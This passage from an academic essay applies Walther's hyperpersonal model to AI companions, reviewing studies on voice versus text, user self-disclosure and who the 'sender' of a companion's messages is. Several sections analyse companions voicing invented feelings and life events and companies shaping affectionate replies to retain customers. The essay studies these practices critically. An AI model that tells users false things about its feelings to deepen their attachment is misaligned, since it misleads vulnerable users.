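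By the definition used here, a user who finds such a voice warm isn't idealising it, because the voice does sound warm. But the user may infer something false from that warmth. A catch in a friend's voice is evidence that the friend is upset, because most people find it hard to fake one convincingly. In Walther's terms, the voice has some warranting value. A synthetic voice has almost none as evidence of feeling, even if the listener hears the same catch, because the company that makes claims about the companion's emotions also controls how it sounds. Voice may therefore fill some of the gaps that text leaves while giving users new grounds for false beliefs about what the companion feels.

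Developers now have fairly direct control over how a synthetic voice sounds. *MOSS-8B voice-acting · prompting ablation*, from LAION, a non-profit that releases open AI models and datasets, tests a model that takes instructions about which emotion to perform. LAION generated 1,631 clips from three very emotional texts, using six emotions and 20 styles of instruction, and other models scored the clips for qualities such as energy, expressiveness and authenticity. LAION's first conclusion was that the performance depends mostly on the text. Much of what sounds like an affectionate voice may therefore come from affectionate wording, which a typed companion can use too. Because models scored the clips, the test doesn't show how human listeners would react.

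Research on human speakers suggests that delivery has an effect of its own. McGill University describes an experiment by Domínguez-Arriola and Pell in which 20 people recorded short anecdotes, some interesting and some boring, in both a neutral voice and an "engaging" one, as if they were trying to make a connection. One of the researchers concluded that interesting content may help sustain a first conversation, but that sounding engaging may matter more for whether someone wants to talk to the speaker again. A person can keep up an engaging voice for an anecdote or a first date, but probably not for every conversation over two years. Software can keep it up for that long, and its developer may have commercial reasons to make it do so.

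Speech puts time pressure on the machine too. A typed reply can take several seconds without anyone minding, but the same silence on a call can sound like reluctance or a lost connection. A voice companion therefore has less time to draft and check a reply, and it can't delete a bad sentence once it has started speaking. Unlike a person, though, it has no embarrassment that the lack of time could reveal.

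A synthetic voice can also reveal more of the software's flaws than a typed reply would. It may mispronounce the name of a user's sister, deliver bad news in a cheerful tone or pause for no apparent reason. Such slips might startle the user.

How much a user's voice reveals to the companion also depends on how the companion works. A user whose voice cracks has lost control over a cue, but in the modular version the language model never receives it. A speech-to-speech model can respond to the crack. If it responds well, the user may feel understood to a degree that text rarely allows. That feeling has more to do with the companion's responsiveness than with gaps in what the user knows about it.

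### Four weeks of talking to ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on voice and text chatbots, run by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice with one of three types of conversation. Some people could talk about anything, some received a daily personal topic, such as what they were most grateful for, and others received a daily impersonal topic, such as how historical events had shaped technology.

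The researchers instructed the engaging voice version of the model to be more responsive and expressive in both its intonation and what it said, and the neutral version to behave more professionally. Any difference between the voice groups and the text group could therefore have come from the wording rather than the sound.

Fang and colleagues measured loneliness, time spent with other people, problematic use of the chatbot and emotional dependence on it. The dependence scale covered a feeling of needing the chatbot and distress at being separated from it. Distress at separation is also part of attachment, so dependence is the closest of the four outcomes to attachment. None of them measures idealisation.

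The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported that among people who spent the same amount of time with the chatbot, those using either voice ended the month with less loneliness, dependence and problematic use than those using text. These advantages faded with heavier daily use, especially for the neutral voice. The latest version, from October 2025, reports no significant effects of voice or conversation type, but it does report that people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes.

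One good reason to prefer the later account is that voice's advantage in the first version depended on comparing people who spent equal time with the chatbot, but the type of chatbot affected how long they spent. The text group averaged 4.35 minutes a day, the neutral-voice group 5.56 and the engaging-voice group 6.16. Someone who used the chatbot for six minutes a day was therefore unusually keen for the text group but typical of the engaging-voice group. Matching people on time compares keen text users with ordinary voice users, a mismatch that random assignment is supposed to prevent. Because keen users also tended to be more dependent, this comparison can make voice look protective even if it has no effect.

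The effects in the first version were small. On a five-point scale, dependence was 0.07 points lower with the neutral voice than with text, and 0.11 points lower with the engaging voice. The extra minutes are also hard to interpret, because listening to a reply usually takes longer than reading it.

The trial found no effect, but it had a limited chance of finding one. About 72% of the participants had never used a companion chatbot. The average dependence score after the first week was 1.45, close to the minimum of 1, and even the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day over the month. The trial is good evidence that switching an ordinary adult from text to voice for a few minutes a day makes little difference within a month, but it provides little evidence about a lonely person who talks to a companion for two hours every night.

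The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so finding no difference between voice and text could mean that both are harmless or that both do similar harm. Fortune (2026) reported on a 28-day study of 12,365 people in which half had personal conversations with chatbots by text and the rest went about their lives as usual. The chatbot users found the conversations pleasant, but compared with the other group they became lonelier and less satisfied with life, and they spent less time with friends and family. The study did not test voice, but its results suggest that text is not a harmless baseline and that enjoying the conversations is a poor guide to their effects.

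### Why heavy voice users look different

OpenAI's data on its own customers seem to show a larger difference between voice and text. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used a language model to search conversations for emotional cues, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot calling someone by a pet name. In a preliminary analysis of 398,707 conversations from late 2024, most of these cues were three to ten times as common in voice conversations as in text.

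The researchers then examined heavy users of Advanced Voice Mode, ChatGPT's speech-to-speech version at the time. Anyone who ranked among the top 1,000 users by number of voice messages on a given day joined the group and stayed in it for the rest of the study. The researchers compared this group with a random sample of people who used the same mode. Emotional cues were generally more common among the heavy users.

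The survey differences were much smaller. Of the 4,076 people who replied, 1,743 were heavy users. They were slightly more likely than the others to consider ChatGPT a friend and to find talking to it more comfortable than talking to someone face to face, but only a minority of either group held these views. Heavy users also reported slightly more distress at changes to the chatbot's voice or personality, which is the survey's most direct sign of attachment because it concerns the loss of something familiar. The survey may have missed many of the people who used voice most, because it appeared only on ChatGPT's website and Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones.

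Because people choose whether to type or talk, voice and text conversations could differ greatly even if voice affects nobody. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 users want to talk about their feelings, and half of them choose voice because it seems more natural. Of the other 900, who want help with spreadsheets and recipes, only 150 choose voice. A quarter of voice users will then be talking about their feelings, compared with about 6% of text users. That fourfold difference is within the range that Phang and colleagues found, and it would arise without voice changing what anyone talked about.

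In the randomised trial, the researchers assigned participants to voice or text regardless of which they preferred, so preferences could not create a difference between the groups. Self-selection can therefore explain why voice conversations were much more emotional on the platform while voice had no significant effect in the trial. It can also explain why voluntary heavy use went with worse outcomes in the trial, since participants could still choose how long to talk, and those who were already struggling may have talked for longer.

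A smaller finding in the platform data also counts against the idea that expressive sound drives emotional conversation. Conversations in ChatGPT's older Standard Voice Mode, which used the modular design, contained slightly more emotional cues on average than those in the more expressive Advanced Voice Mode. Phang and colleagues suggest that users had not yet got used to the newer mode. It is also possible that people were drawn to speaking aloud and cared less about how well the system picked up their voices.

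Self-selection doesn't prove that voice is harmless, though. People who want comfort may choose voice, which may then deepen their attachment in particular. The trial would probably have missed this, because it averaged over nearly a thousand participants, few of whom arrived with much attachment to a chatbot. To test for the effect, researchers would need to recruit people who already turn to AI for comfort and randomly assign them to talk or type. Many would presumably object to losing their usual way of talking, and the strength of their objections would also be informative.

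### Does a voice leave less to imagine?

The trial and the platform analysis provide some evidence on attachment and dependence but very little on idealisation, which the channel process is supposed to affect. Two studies from 2026 are more relevant to idealisation, although neither measured it directly.

Liu and Wei (2026), in *From Voice to Valor*, had 125 university students interact daily with an AI companion for 14 days, using text, a machine-like voice or a human-like voice. In their preliminary results, the human-like voice made the companion seem more intelligent. Simple comparisons between the groups showed no effect on the students' social confidence or on self-expansion, the sense that a relationship adds to who one is and what one can do. Liu and Wei think voice may still affect social confidence indirectly. Their experiment did not measure attachment.

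Walther and colleagues also asked their interviewers to judge intelligence, but the men in that experiment seemed, if anything, more intelligent when they typed, whereas the companion seemed more intelligent with a human-like voice. A possible explanation, based on the asymmetry of control, is that speaking aloud added hesitations to the men's answers but only fluency to the companion's. The comparison is loose because the two experiments differed in almost every other respect.

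If the same language model wrote the replies in all three groups, the human-like voice led students to rate the companion as more intelligent without making it more capable. That would be close to idealisation, and would go against the prediction that voice reduces it. But intelligence is only one part of an impression, and nobody compared the students' ratings with how capable the companion was.

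In *If I Can See You*, Chen, Zhan and Jin (2026) asked what users expect to happen when a companion gains a visible body. They recruited 17 people from AI companion communities on Reddit, 12 of whom described their companion as a close friend and five as a romantic partner. For three weeks, the participants kept a photo diary of moments when they talked to their companion or could imagine doing so. The researchers then used generative AI to add the companion to many of the photos, as it might appear through mixed-reality glasses, and interviewed the participants about the edited photos.

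Some of them described the receiver process almost exactly as Walther does. One man, who was in a romantic relationship with his Replika, said a visible body would feel more real but that "my mind doesn't fill in the gaps" as it can with voice alone. With only a voice, he could imagine the companion's looks and personality. Another man, who used Grok's companion Ani, said a virtual body might have only a few gestures, whereas a voice pushes the user to imagine the scene.

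These remarks suggest that a speaking companion still leaves plenty of room for idealisation. People can hear its voice but can still imagine its appearance, location and gestures. However, the interviews compared voice to a body rather than to text, so they don't show whether people imagine less once a text-based companion starts to talk. The participants were also reacting to edited photographs, and the researchers did not use a scale to measure how favourably participants imagined their companions.

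In these interviews, many participants expected a visible companion to feel more present and more comforting, including some who worried about its effect on their imagination. One man said that having his companion occupy space would make it feel "more like an actual entity", but also warned that too much embodiment might break the fantasy. If both expectations are right, adding cues can reduce idealisation and strengthen attachment at the same time. The hyperpersonal model does not easily explain this, because it attributes unusual intimacy to unusually favourable impressions. A voice could have the same double effect. A study that measured only attachment would then appear to show that the channel process had failed, even though idealisation had gone down.

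The interviews also suggest that the channel can matter simply because each one suits different parts of the day. A man who imagined his companion in the kitchen wanted it to switch to voice alone, since watching it might make him burn the food. A woman wanted company while driving, but not a distracting figure in the car. Another would happily text from the bath but wouldn't want a lifelike companion standing there. Voice suits the many hours when people's hands and eyes are busy. A companion that can talk during those hours may become part of someone's routine, and be missed when it goes, even if the user never idealised it.

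## The user as sender: do people show a machine their best side?

Users of AI companions spend much of their conversations talking about themselves. In the hyperpersonal model, everyone is both a sender and a receiver, so the model predicts that users will take care over how they come across, and more care with a partner who appeals to them.

Walther (2007), in *Selective self-presentation in computer-mediated communication*, tested this on students who believed they were joining an asynchronous online discussion with one other person. Some expected a prestigious professor and others a high-school loner from another state, both described in detail. The rest expected another college student and knew only a name. Walther recorded each message as the student composed it, and a separate group rated how desirable each kind of partner would be.

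Students made more deletions, backspaces and insertions when writing to more desirable partners, according to Walther's handbook chapter, *Computer-Mediated Communication and Interpersonal Relations*. Raters also found more affection in the more heavily edited messages. The students did not spend longer on messages to desirable partners or report writing them more mindfully, so they may have edited them more without noticing.

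Men who thought they were writing to a male high-school student edited more and wrote more warmly than those writing to a male professor or fellow student, even though high-school students were the least desired partners. Walther suggests that people who expect an unpleasant conversation sometimes overcompensate by being especially nice. He describes the paper's support for the model as partial.

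No professor was waiting for these messages, so the extra editing depended only on what the students believed about the recipient. A user who thought a machine worth impressing could presumably edit just as carefully for it. But students might also have feared the professor's poor opinion, and the experiment can't separate that fear from the wish to be liked. The two usually go together when the partner is a person. With an AI companion, a user may have the wish without the fear, because they can find the companion appealing while thinking it incapable of judging anyone.

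Someone talking to a voice companion can't edit in the way Walther measured, but can still choose what to mention.

### Six people and Little Ice

*The media inequality* (Mou and Xu, 2017) compared how the same people came across in conversations with a chatbot and with a human. The chatbot was Little Ice, which Microsoft launched in China in 2014 with the persona of a lively and sometimes naughty 17-year-old girl. Volunteers shared their first conversations with Little Ice and with an ordinary friend, both from the messaging app WeChat. They had these conversations before they heard of the study, so they weren't performing for researchers.

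Six people's transcripts were usable. The researchers recruited 245 readers, each of whom read both of one person's conversations and rated that person's character on seven-point scales. The readers didn't know that the two transcripts came from the same person or that one involved a chatbot. The six people also rated themselves.

| Average rating | With a human | With Little Ice | Self-rating |
|---|---|---|---|
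| Self-disclosure | 4.03 | 3.30 | 5.01 |
| Agreeableness | 4.37 | 3.84 | 4.79 |
| Conscientiousness | 4.29 | 3.80 | 4.66 |
| Extraversion | 4.21 | 3.79 | 4.05 |
| Openness | 4.10 | 3.87 | 5.27 |
| Neuroticism | 3.69 | 3.98 | 3.21 |

People made a better impression with humans than with the chatbot on all of these measures. This is what we would expect if they present themselves selectively to other people but not to a machine. Mou and Xu had reasoned that fear of moral judgement keeps people polite and discreet, and that this fear would vanish with a chatbot. That could explain why the six seemed less agreeable with the chatbot, but not why they seemed to disclose less.

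However, the disclosure score may not measure disclosure. The sample item that Mou and Xu give from the scale is that people frequently tell the person "about themselves", which is about whether others open up to the person, not whether the person opens up to them. The conversations also had different purposes. The six talked to humans to introduce a company, choose courses or plan a joint project, often with someone they would meet again, whereas they talked to Little Ice to try out a novelty. Mou and Xu also suggest that Little Ice's naughty manner provoked some of the neurotic replies.

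The 245 readers make the averages fairly precise, but the averages describe only six people. Little Ice also predates large language models, and Mou and Xu warned against drawing lasting conclusions from the technology of the day. A current companion can follow up on a remark about a difficult sister in a way Little Ice probably couldn't, which gives the user more reason to keep talking.

### Less effort for a machine

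Later experiments varied what people believed about their partner while keeping the partner the same. *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes one by Warren-Smith, Laban and colleagues. Twenty-two adults each talked to two identical chatbots that followed the same script. The researchers introduced one as "Chatbot D12" and the other as a human research assistant called Sam. The questions covered health, work, social life and personal goals.

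People wrote longer answers to Sam, felt they had disclosed more, and found the conversation more comforting. Most of them suspected Sam was also a chatbot, so the introduction seems to have worked without being believed. This is relevant to companions, which generally have a human name and a life story that users know to be invented. However, the sample was only 22 people, and each met both versions, so some may have guessed what the researchers were looking for.

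Two of the smaller differences went the other way. Participants rated D12 as slightly friendlier, and their answers to it contained stronger emotions, both positive and negative. Participants may have made more effort for Sam and been less guarded with D12. If so, a word count would not show that they were less guarded.

Other studies support the finding about effort. Kleinert and colleagues found that people wrote less when they thought their partner was an AI. Mou and Xu cite a 2003 study by Shechtman and Horowitz in which people who believed they were talking to a person used more words than those who believed they were talking to a computer. They also made about four times as many remarks about the relationship, such as saying that they would be glad to have the other person by their side. Such remarks are among the plainest ways to seek someone's liking.

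*Digital Confessions* reports an experiment with 286 people in which participants' disclosures to a chatbot were, by their own account, as intimate as disclosures to a human.

### Wanting to be liked and not being judged

Some of the apparent disagreement comes from treating disclosure as a single behaviour with a single motive. In Walther's model, people disclose to be liked. But people also disclose because nobody is judging them, as they might in a diary, and the model doesn't describe this.

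The two motives should lead people to disclose different things. Someone who wants to be liked will tell a flattering or endearing story and leave out the shameful one, while someone who feels unobserved has less reason to leave it out. People who normally worry most about what others think have the most to gain from feeling unobserved.

*The influence of communicating agent on users' willingness to interact* (Zhou and Li, 2024) reports this second pattern in three experiments on online marketing. People were more willing to interact with a chatbot than with a human agent because they were less concerned about the impression they made. The difference was particularly strong for people high in public self-consciousness and when the conversation called for sensitive information. Zhou and Li connect this to *mianzi*, the Chinese idea of social standing in the eyes of others, which makes people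 careful about discussing their health or finances. Their experiments measured willingness to interact with a business, though, so they don't show how much people would tell a companion.

*The Potential of Chatbots for Emotional Support and Promoting Mental Well-Being* cites work by Lucas and colleagues in which people were more willing to share personal information with agents operated by a machine than with those operated by a human. A 2026 study of medical chatbots, *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, summarises a group of studies in which people who thought their partner was a computer reported less fear of disclosure and less effort to manage impressions. It also notes contrary evidence that distrust of algorithms may outweigh this effect in healthcare. A user who remembers that a company may store the conversation still has a potential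 audience.

Besides freedom from judgement, a machine offers relief from the worry of burdening other people. In *Navigating self-injury in a digital world*, a 2026 interview study, adolescents who had struggled with self-injury described this worry. One said it was almost easier to open up to an AI "because you know it's not human". Another could "rant guilt free" because a bot can't find anyone annoying. The first adolescent also felt that the emotional connection was lost, so being at ease with the AI did not mean feeling close to it.

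These findings help explain how people can feel comfortable speaking aloud to a companion without being able to edit what they say. Walther's handbook chapter discusses Caplan's research, which found that people who are anxious and unskilled in face-to-face conversation find the internet especially appealing because it lets them control their messages, which reduces their anxiety. An anxious person talking to a voice companion loses most of that control, but may not need it if a clumsy sentence has no social consequences.

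If the relief depends on feeling unobserved, a more human companion could weaken it. *From robots to chatbots*, a review, describes a study in which people told a counselling chatbot less when its interface included a visual cue. Yet people told Sam more than they told D12. A human-sounding voice could therefore encourage users to make an effort but discourage them from confessing, and which effect is stronger probably depends on the subject. People have little to be ashamed of when answering ordinary questions about work and goals, so thinking that someone is listening does little to discourage them. This would reconcile Warren-Smith's results with Zhou and Li's, but it is a guess made after the fact, and it doesn't readily explain why *Digital Confessions* found no difference.

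Some disclosure may need neither motive, since people often explain why they want something when they ask for it. *Personally speaking* (2026) found strong evidence that people disclose things about themselves even to an assistant designed for tasks.

### Confiding makes the confider feel closer

A user's disclosures could also affect the user's own feelings. Collins and Miller pooled earlier research in *Self-disclosure and liking* (1994) and found support for three effects. People who disclose intimate things tend to be more liked, people disclose more to those they already like, and people come to like someone as a result of disclosing to them.

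Only the last of these matters here, because it happens on the discloser's side. A plausible explanation is self-perception, in which people infer their feelings from their own behaviour. Someone who has just described the worst year of their life may conclude they must trust the listener.

Walther's handbook chapter proposes adding the effect of people's own disclosures to the hyperpersonal cycle. If people disclose proportionately more when typing to each other than they would in person, some of the closeness they attribute to their partner may come from what they disclosed themselves. Walther presented this as a new hypothesis that still needed testing. Its premise is also disputed, since the pooled studies that Scott and Fullwood reviewed did not find more disclosure online.

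In *Self-disclosure and liking in computer-mediated communication*, Kashian, Walther and colleagues tested whether people like those they disclose to. They had pairs of friends or strangers disclose to each other by text chat, and the data did not support the proposition.

A follow-up, *The Effect of Message Persistence and Disclosure on Liking in Computer-Mediated Communication* (Walther, Kashian and colleagues, 2018), suggests that the effect may need particular conditions. Typed messages stay on the screen, where their writer can reread them and draw conclusions about their own feelings. The experiment found that this persistence intensified liking in combination with how the partner responded to disclosures. If rereading matters, the effect should be weaker for voice companions, since spoken words vanish unless the app displays a transcript. The partner's response also matters, and a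 companion can respond sympathetically every time.

The self-perception explanation does not require a human listener. The user draws the conclusion from their own behaviour, so the listener only has to be something the user can feel close to. An experiment by Ho, Hancock and Miner (2018) supports this. Participants discussed either their feelings about a concern or their schedule for the day. According to Public Health Post's *Chatbot Chats to Improve Health*, everyone talked to a human, but the researchers told some of them that it was a chatbot. *Replika in the Metaverse* reports that the 98 participants gained as many emotional, relational and psychological benefits from disclosing to a supposed chatbot as to a supposed person, and that disclosing feelings rather than facts produced the psychological benefits.

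Participants therefore did not need to believe that a human was listening, although a human still wrote the replies. In the study by Kleinert and colleagues, a language model wrote the replies for half of the participants, and closeness rose even when the partner was labelled as AI. But participants in both experiments sent and received messages, so neither experiment can show how much of the closeness came from their own disclosures. In Kleinert's first study, people who disclosed more did not reliably feel closer.

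A cleaner test would have half the participants tell a companion something intimate and the other half describe their day, with the companion giving everyone the same brief acknowledgement. If the intimate group came to like the companion more, the companion's replies could hardly explain the difference.

### Which half of the sender's role survives

In Walther's model, the sender manages an impression and reveals personal information. Impression management seems to weaken with a machine. People write less to it, try less often to win its affection and worry less about how they look. They also have little reason to work for the approval of a companion whose persona guarantees it. The answers to Sam suggest that people still make some social effort. Replika users who felt guilty about neglecting their companion plainly cared about its supposed feelings, but they were trying to look after it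 rather than impress it.

Self-disclosure carries over to AI companions better than selective self-presentation does, though the motive is different. *Replika in the Metaverse* cites interviews by Skjuve and colleagues with 18 people whose conversations with Replika moved from superficial topics to emotional ones as their trust grew. Users can open up in this way without wanting Replika's good opinion.

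The change of motive may even strengthen the bond in one respect. People who win affection with an edited version of themselves can always suspect that they would lose it if the other person knew more. Someone who has told a companion the unedited version and received a warm reply doesn't have this worry, and may feel accepted as they are. The hyperpersonal model doesn't account for that feeling because, in it, senders hide their faults.

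## The machine as sender: what selective self-presentation assumes

A man who leaves his divorce out of a dating profile knows that he is divorced, hopes the women who read the profile will like him, chooses what to include, and runs some risk that a mutual friend will mention his ex-wife. Walther can take all of this for granted because his theory is about human communication. He doesn't need to argue that senders want anything when he writes that people online can send only the cues they want others to have.

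His accounts of senders and of warranting, taken together, rely on five premises:

1. The sender has a self apart from the presentation.
2. The sender knows that self, at least in part.
3. The sender wants this particular receiver to like them.
4. The sender picks cues to that end.
5. Facts outside the conversation could expose the sender.

Some of these are less demanding than they look. People can pick cues without deliberating, as Walther's students seem to have done when they edited more for a professor. The risk of exposure isn't strictly part of selective self-presentation, since someone could improve their image without risking exposure, but it belongs on the list because it limits how far people go.

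### Lying is not the problem

The hyperpersonal model doesn't require an honest sender. Walther and Whitty apply it to romance scams, in which almost nothing the victim learns about the partner is true. When a companion tells a user that it missed them, most people would say that the statement is false, but that alone doesn't mean the sender process fails.

For *The Scammers Persuasive Techniques Model*, Whitty (2013) interviewed 20 victims of romance scams. Sixteen had lost money, from £300 to £240,000. The scammers used stolen photographs and invented partners the victims would find ideal, such as an army general or a widowed businessman with a child. They claimed to be abroad, which excused them from meeting and left plenty of time for emails and instant messages. Whitty calls the resulting relationships hyperpersonal, because the scammer had the time and the knowledge to present the ideal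 person.

All five premises hold for the scammer, even though the self presented is false. Scammers have a self apart from the general they are playing, and know enough about it to keep it out of the emails. They want this victim's affection, if only to get the victim's money, and choose their words accordingly. Wang and Dickinson (2025) tested this last point in *Hyperpersonal feedback and online romance fraud*. Posing as a fictional victim, they exchanged a series of emails with 94 romance fraudsters and randomly varied the reward the victim seemed to offer. The fraudsters adapted their self-presentation to the impressions the victim's replies gave.

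The scammers in Whitty's interviews also had to avoid exposure. Victims often asked for proof, and the scammers sent boarding passes and documents with fake letterheads. When one woman wondered why an American general would fly with a Nigerian airline, the scammer added a Nigerian ambassador to the story. Many of the stories included lawyers, doctors and diplomats who seemed to confirm what the general said. One woman told Whitty that she had felt close to the diplomat and missed his friendship "even now".

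She was missing a character whom somebody had made up to get her money. A scam, like a companion, therefore separates the persona the receiver likes from whoever or whatever produces the messages. Unlike a companion, a scam has a person behind the persona, and that person meets all five conditions. A gang that shared the typing would complicate this, but each member would still know the truth and have something to lose.

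### Four candidates for the sender

An AI companion has four candidates for the role of sender, and each meets only some of the conditions that selective self-presentation assumes. The language model generates the words, the persona is the character who seems to say them, the company builds and sells the product, and the user often configures it.

| Premise | Language model | Persona | Company | User who configures it |
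|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a self apart from the presentation | Disputed | No, except for secrets in its description | Has undisclosed facts, though hardly a self | Yes, but isn't presenting it |
| Knows that self | Disputed | Only in the story | Mostly | Mostly |
| Wants this user's liking | Tends to produce likeable replies, whoever the user is | Only in the story | Wants customers in general | Wants to like the companion |
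| Picks cues to that end | Yes, as it generates each reply | No | Yes, in advance | Yes, through settings and feedback |
| Could be exposed by outside facts | In part | No | Yes | No |

The same language model can voice a shy librarian for one user and a pirate for the next, so it is more than any one persona. Developers also train it to have a default manner, which a persona description partly overrides. People disagree about whether any of this amounts to a self. Even if it does, it is not the kind of self that selective self-presentation hides. A man with a cheerful dating profile is leaving out his own bad days, but the system voicing the librarian could equally have voiced the pirate.

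The language model selects the words, but not every endearing phrase is meant to win the user over. *Simulated Affection, Engineered Trust* (2025) describes a review by Akbulut and colleagues of how AI systems come to seem human. Developers add some features deliberately, such as avatars and typing icons, while others, such as emotive language, can be a by-product of training on human conversations. The user can't tell whether an "I missed you" is deliberate or a by-product, and the same is true of a synthetic "um".

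Unlike a person, a persona has very little to hide. Suppose its description makes it a 29-year-old nurse who loves jazz. It has no middle name to hide before a user asks for one. The language model then generates "Rose", and other software may or may not save it. The exception is a secret written into the description, such as a broken engagement that the nurse will mention only after several weeks. The user can then discover something the persona had held back, although the writer of the description made that decision.

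The early history of Replika shows how the self behind the presentation can disappear from a product. *We Share an Unbreakable Bond* (Rocha, 2025) reports that Replika's creator, Eugenia Kuyda, began with a chatbot meant to speak like her friend Roman Mazurenko, who had died suddenly. She built it from messages he had sent to her and others, and his friends could judge how well it matched the man they remembered. Kuyda then conceived of Replika as a copy of its user, "the AI app that becomes you". The company later marketed it as "the AI companion who cares", with no person for it to resemble.

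The company is the candidate most like a scammer, because it has its own aims and may prefer not to advertise some facts. This doesn't make its product a fraud, since it tells users that they are talking to an AI. The company also picks cues in advance. Rocha reports that writers, psychologists and poets contributed to Replika's scripted dialogue. Some users attribute the companion's affection to the company. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025) discusses reviews by users who encountered affection from Replika alongside seductive marketing and saw it as a manipulative way to sell them the premium plan. However, a company wants to be liked much as a hotel does, by customers in general rather than by one particular person.

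The user is the oddest of the four because they are both sender and receiver. *Ideal technologies, ideal women* (Depounti, Saukko and Natale, 2022) examines how members of a Reddit forum discussed "training" their Replika girlfriends, drawing on ideas of both the ideal technology and the ideal girlfriend. Like other senders, these users selected favourable cues, but they did so for their own benefit and could hardly hide from themselves what they had asked for.

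A user who has asked for kindness may still be moved by a kind sentence, because the language model's exact words come as a surprise. Similarly, a woman who tells her husband she would like flowers can still enjoy getting them, though she learns less from them about how he feels.

### The partner and the ventriloquist

Users distinguish between these candidate senders. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) draws on 13 interviews, 43 survey responses and more than 41,000 Reddit posts and comments about companion relationships with general-purpose chatbots. People's ideas about their companion depended partly on how much agency they thought it had and how much autonomy they thought the platform allowed it. These ideas also depended on how people pursued the relationship and on any initiative the companion seemed to take.

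Pan, Fortunati and Edwards (2025), in *Grooming an ideal chatbot by training the algorithm*, describe a similar division among Replika's users. They did a digital ethnography, a close study of how people talk and behave online, in a pioneering Replika community. Its members put a great deal of thought and feeling into training the chatbot, hoping it would become their ideal partner. Pan and colleagues call this "immaterial labour", work that produces something like knowledge or emotion rather than a physical object.

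They use the word "ventriloquism" for Replika's double role as the user's partner and as the intermediary between the user and the company. They argue that how users perceive this arrangement helps the company exploit users' intimacy and labour, and obscures the exploitation. This may be surprising, since we might expect people who suspect that a company is speaking through their partner to trust the partner less.

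Rocha's research suggests one reason they might not. She studied posts in a Replika forum with 79,000 members, many of whom distinguished "my" Replika from Replika the company. Certain words trigger scripts, sometimes legal in tone, that can interrupt an intimate conversation. The company uses these scripts to avoid liability for what the chatbot might otherwise generate. Forum members teach each other to recognise, trigger or avoid them. They attribute formal, standard language to the company and treat slang, playfulness and typing mistakes as signs of a real companion.

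Errors are therefore an asset to a companion because they may make it seem more alive. Human senders remove typos to seem more attractive, and Scott and Fullwood's review found that errors make human daters less appealing. More importantly, users who blame the company for cold messages and credit the companion for warm ones can keep a favourable impression of the companion whatever the software produces. People do this for each other too, as when a wife blames her husband's bad temper on his job. But her husband exists apart from his job, while the company is responsible for the system that produces both the legal warning and the affectionate joke.

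Ethnographies of online communities can't show how many users think this way, and people who discuss Replika on forums have probably thought about it more than most users. But these studies do show that some people remain fond of a companion even though they suspect that someone else controls what it says.

### A hired friend and a borrowed love letter

So far, the companion seems to differ from a scammer in that several parties share the sender's functions. That alone may not matter. Imagine a company that employs people to play companions by text. One operator, a student called Tom, plays "Luna" during his shifts, following a script that contains her history and instructions for responding when a user is sad.

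Tom has a self that he has to keep out of the conversation. He chooses the words, within the limits of the script, and a suspicious user might find him out. As long as he gets paid, he may not care whether any particular user likes him or even Luna, though the people who wrote the script care whether users in general like her. No single person meets all five conditions, yet a user who knew only Luna's messages would be in much the same position as the victim of a romance scam, and could idealise her just as easily.

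However, Tom can do some things that matter to the theory. He can get bored and let it show, or grow fond of a lonely user and risk his job by departing from the script. If the user ever learns the truth, they can be angry with him or meet him in person.

Suppose a man asks a language model to write his first message to a woman on a dating site. The machine picks the cues, but they describe him, he wants her to like him, and he will meet her in person on Friday. If he is much less witty than his message, she will notice. The hyperpersonal model easily covers this case, because he is using the language model as a more powerful editing tool than the delete key. It is probably an effective one, given how close Kleinert's participants felt to characters that a language model invented.

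The model can therefore still apply when a machine writes every word. It also matters little if the person at the keyboard is following orders and feels nothing for the receiver. But the companion has nobody behind the persona whom the user might one day discover and who could come to care about this user's good opinion.

### What could catch a companion out?

The woman in the restaurant can compare the man's claims with what she sees of him in person. Before they meet, people have to rely on warranting, an idea that Walther and Malcolm Parks introduced in 2002. A friend's remark or an archived record counts for more than a person's own word because the person can't manipulate it as easily.

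Walther describes an experiment in which he and colleagues made up Facebook profiles where the owner's hints about their looks contradicted comments from friends. Viewers gave more weight to the friends' comments. When the researchers repeated the experiment with extraversion instead of looks, the results were less clear, perhaps because viewers thought that people know their own personalities better than their friends do.

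The prospect of being checked also seems to restrain senders. Walther cites a study by Toma and colleagues in which online daters distorted their profiles less if more of their offline acquaintances knew they were using the service. Warkentin and colleagues compared chat systems, email and social network profiles, and found less deception in each when there were cues to the sender's offline identity. Neither finding proves that accountability makes people honest, because people who intend to lie have a reason not to tell their friends or reveal their real names.

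A user could check some of a companion's claims. Suppose it says, "I spent the afternoon with that jazz album you told me about, and I've never felt this close to anyone." The user did mention an album last week and may be able to find it among the app's saved notes. The claim about the afternoon is false if the product works as described earlier, since the language model generates nothing until other software sends it a prompt. A user could learn this from technical documentation, but few people who think of a companion as a friend would read it.

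"Never felt this close to anyone" is harder to check. The nurse's past relationships exist only in her description, so there is no former boyfriend to contradict her. Other users might report that their companions had said the same thing, which would show that the line was not special but not whether the system felt anything.

Forums are the closest equivalent to a mutual friend who can vouch for someone or warn against them. Members can identify a script and explain that an update has changed everybody's companion, but they know the software and their own companions, not the one the user talks to. The strongest outside evidence generally concerns the product and the company, so court filings and privacy policies would not contradict a claim such as that the nurse loves jazz.

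Exposing a deception doesn't reliably end an attachment, even when the sender is human. Most of Whitty's interviewees said that a friend or relative had told them during the scam that it was a fraud, but they dismissed the warning. Whitty explains this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs, which people can relieve by explaining one of them away. Most of the victims whom the police informed went back to the same scam or fell for a new one. Some scammers admitted the fraud and said that they had genuinely fallen in love while committing it.

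Exposure ruins a romance scammer, but the company doesn't face that risk because it has already told its customers that the companion is an AI. It therefore doesn't have to forge a boarding pass or invent a diplomat, and it can let the persona make extravagant claims about its life and feelings with little risk that anyone will prove them false.

### Can something be a sender without wanting anything?

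A defender of the hyperpersonal model could reply that it doesn't matter to the receiver where favourable cues come from or why they are produced. On this view, the receiver needs only the cues and a partner to attribute them to.

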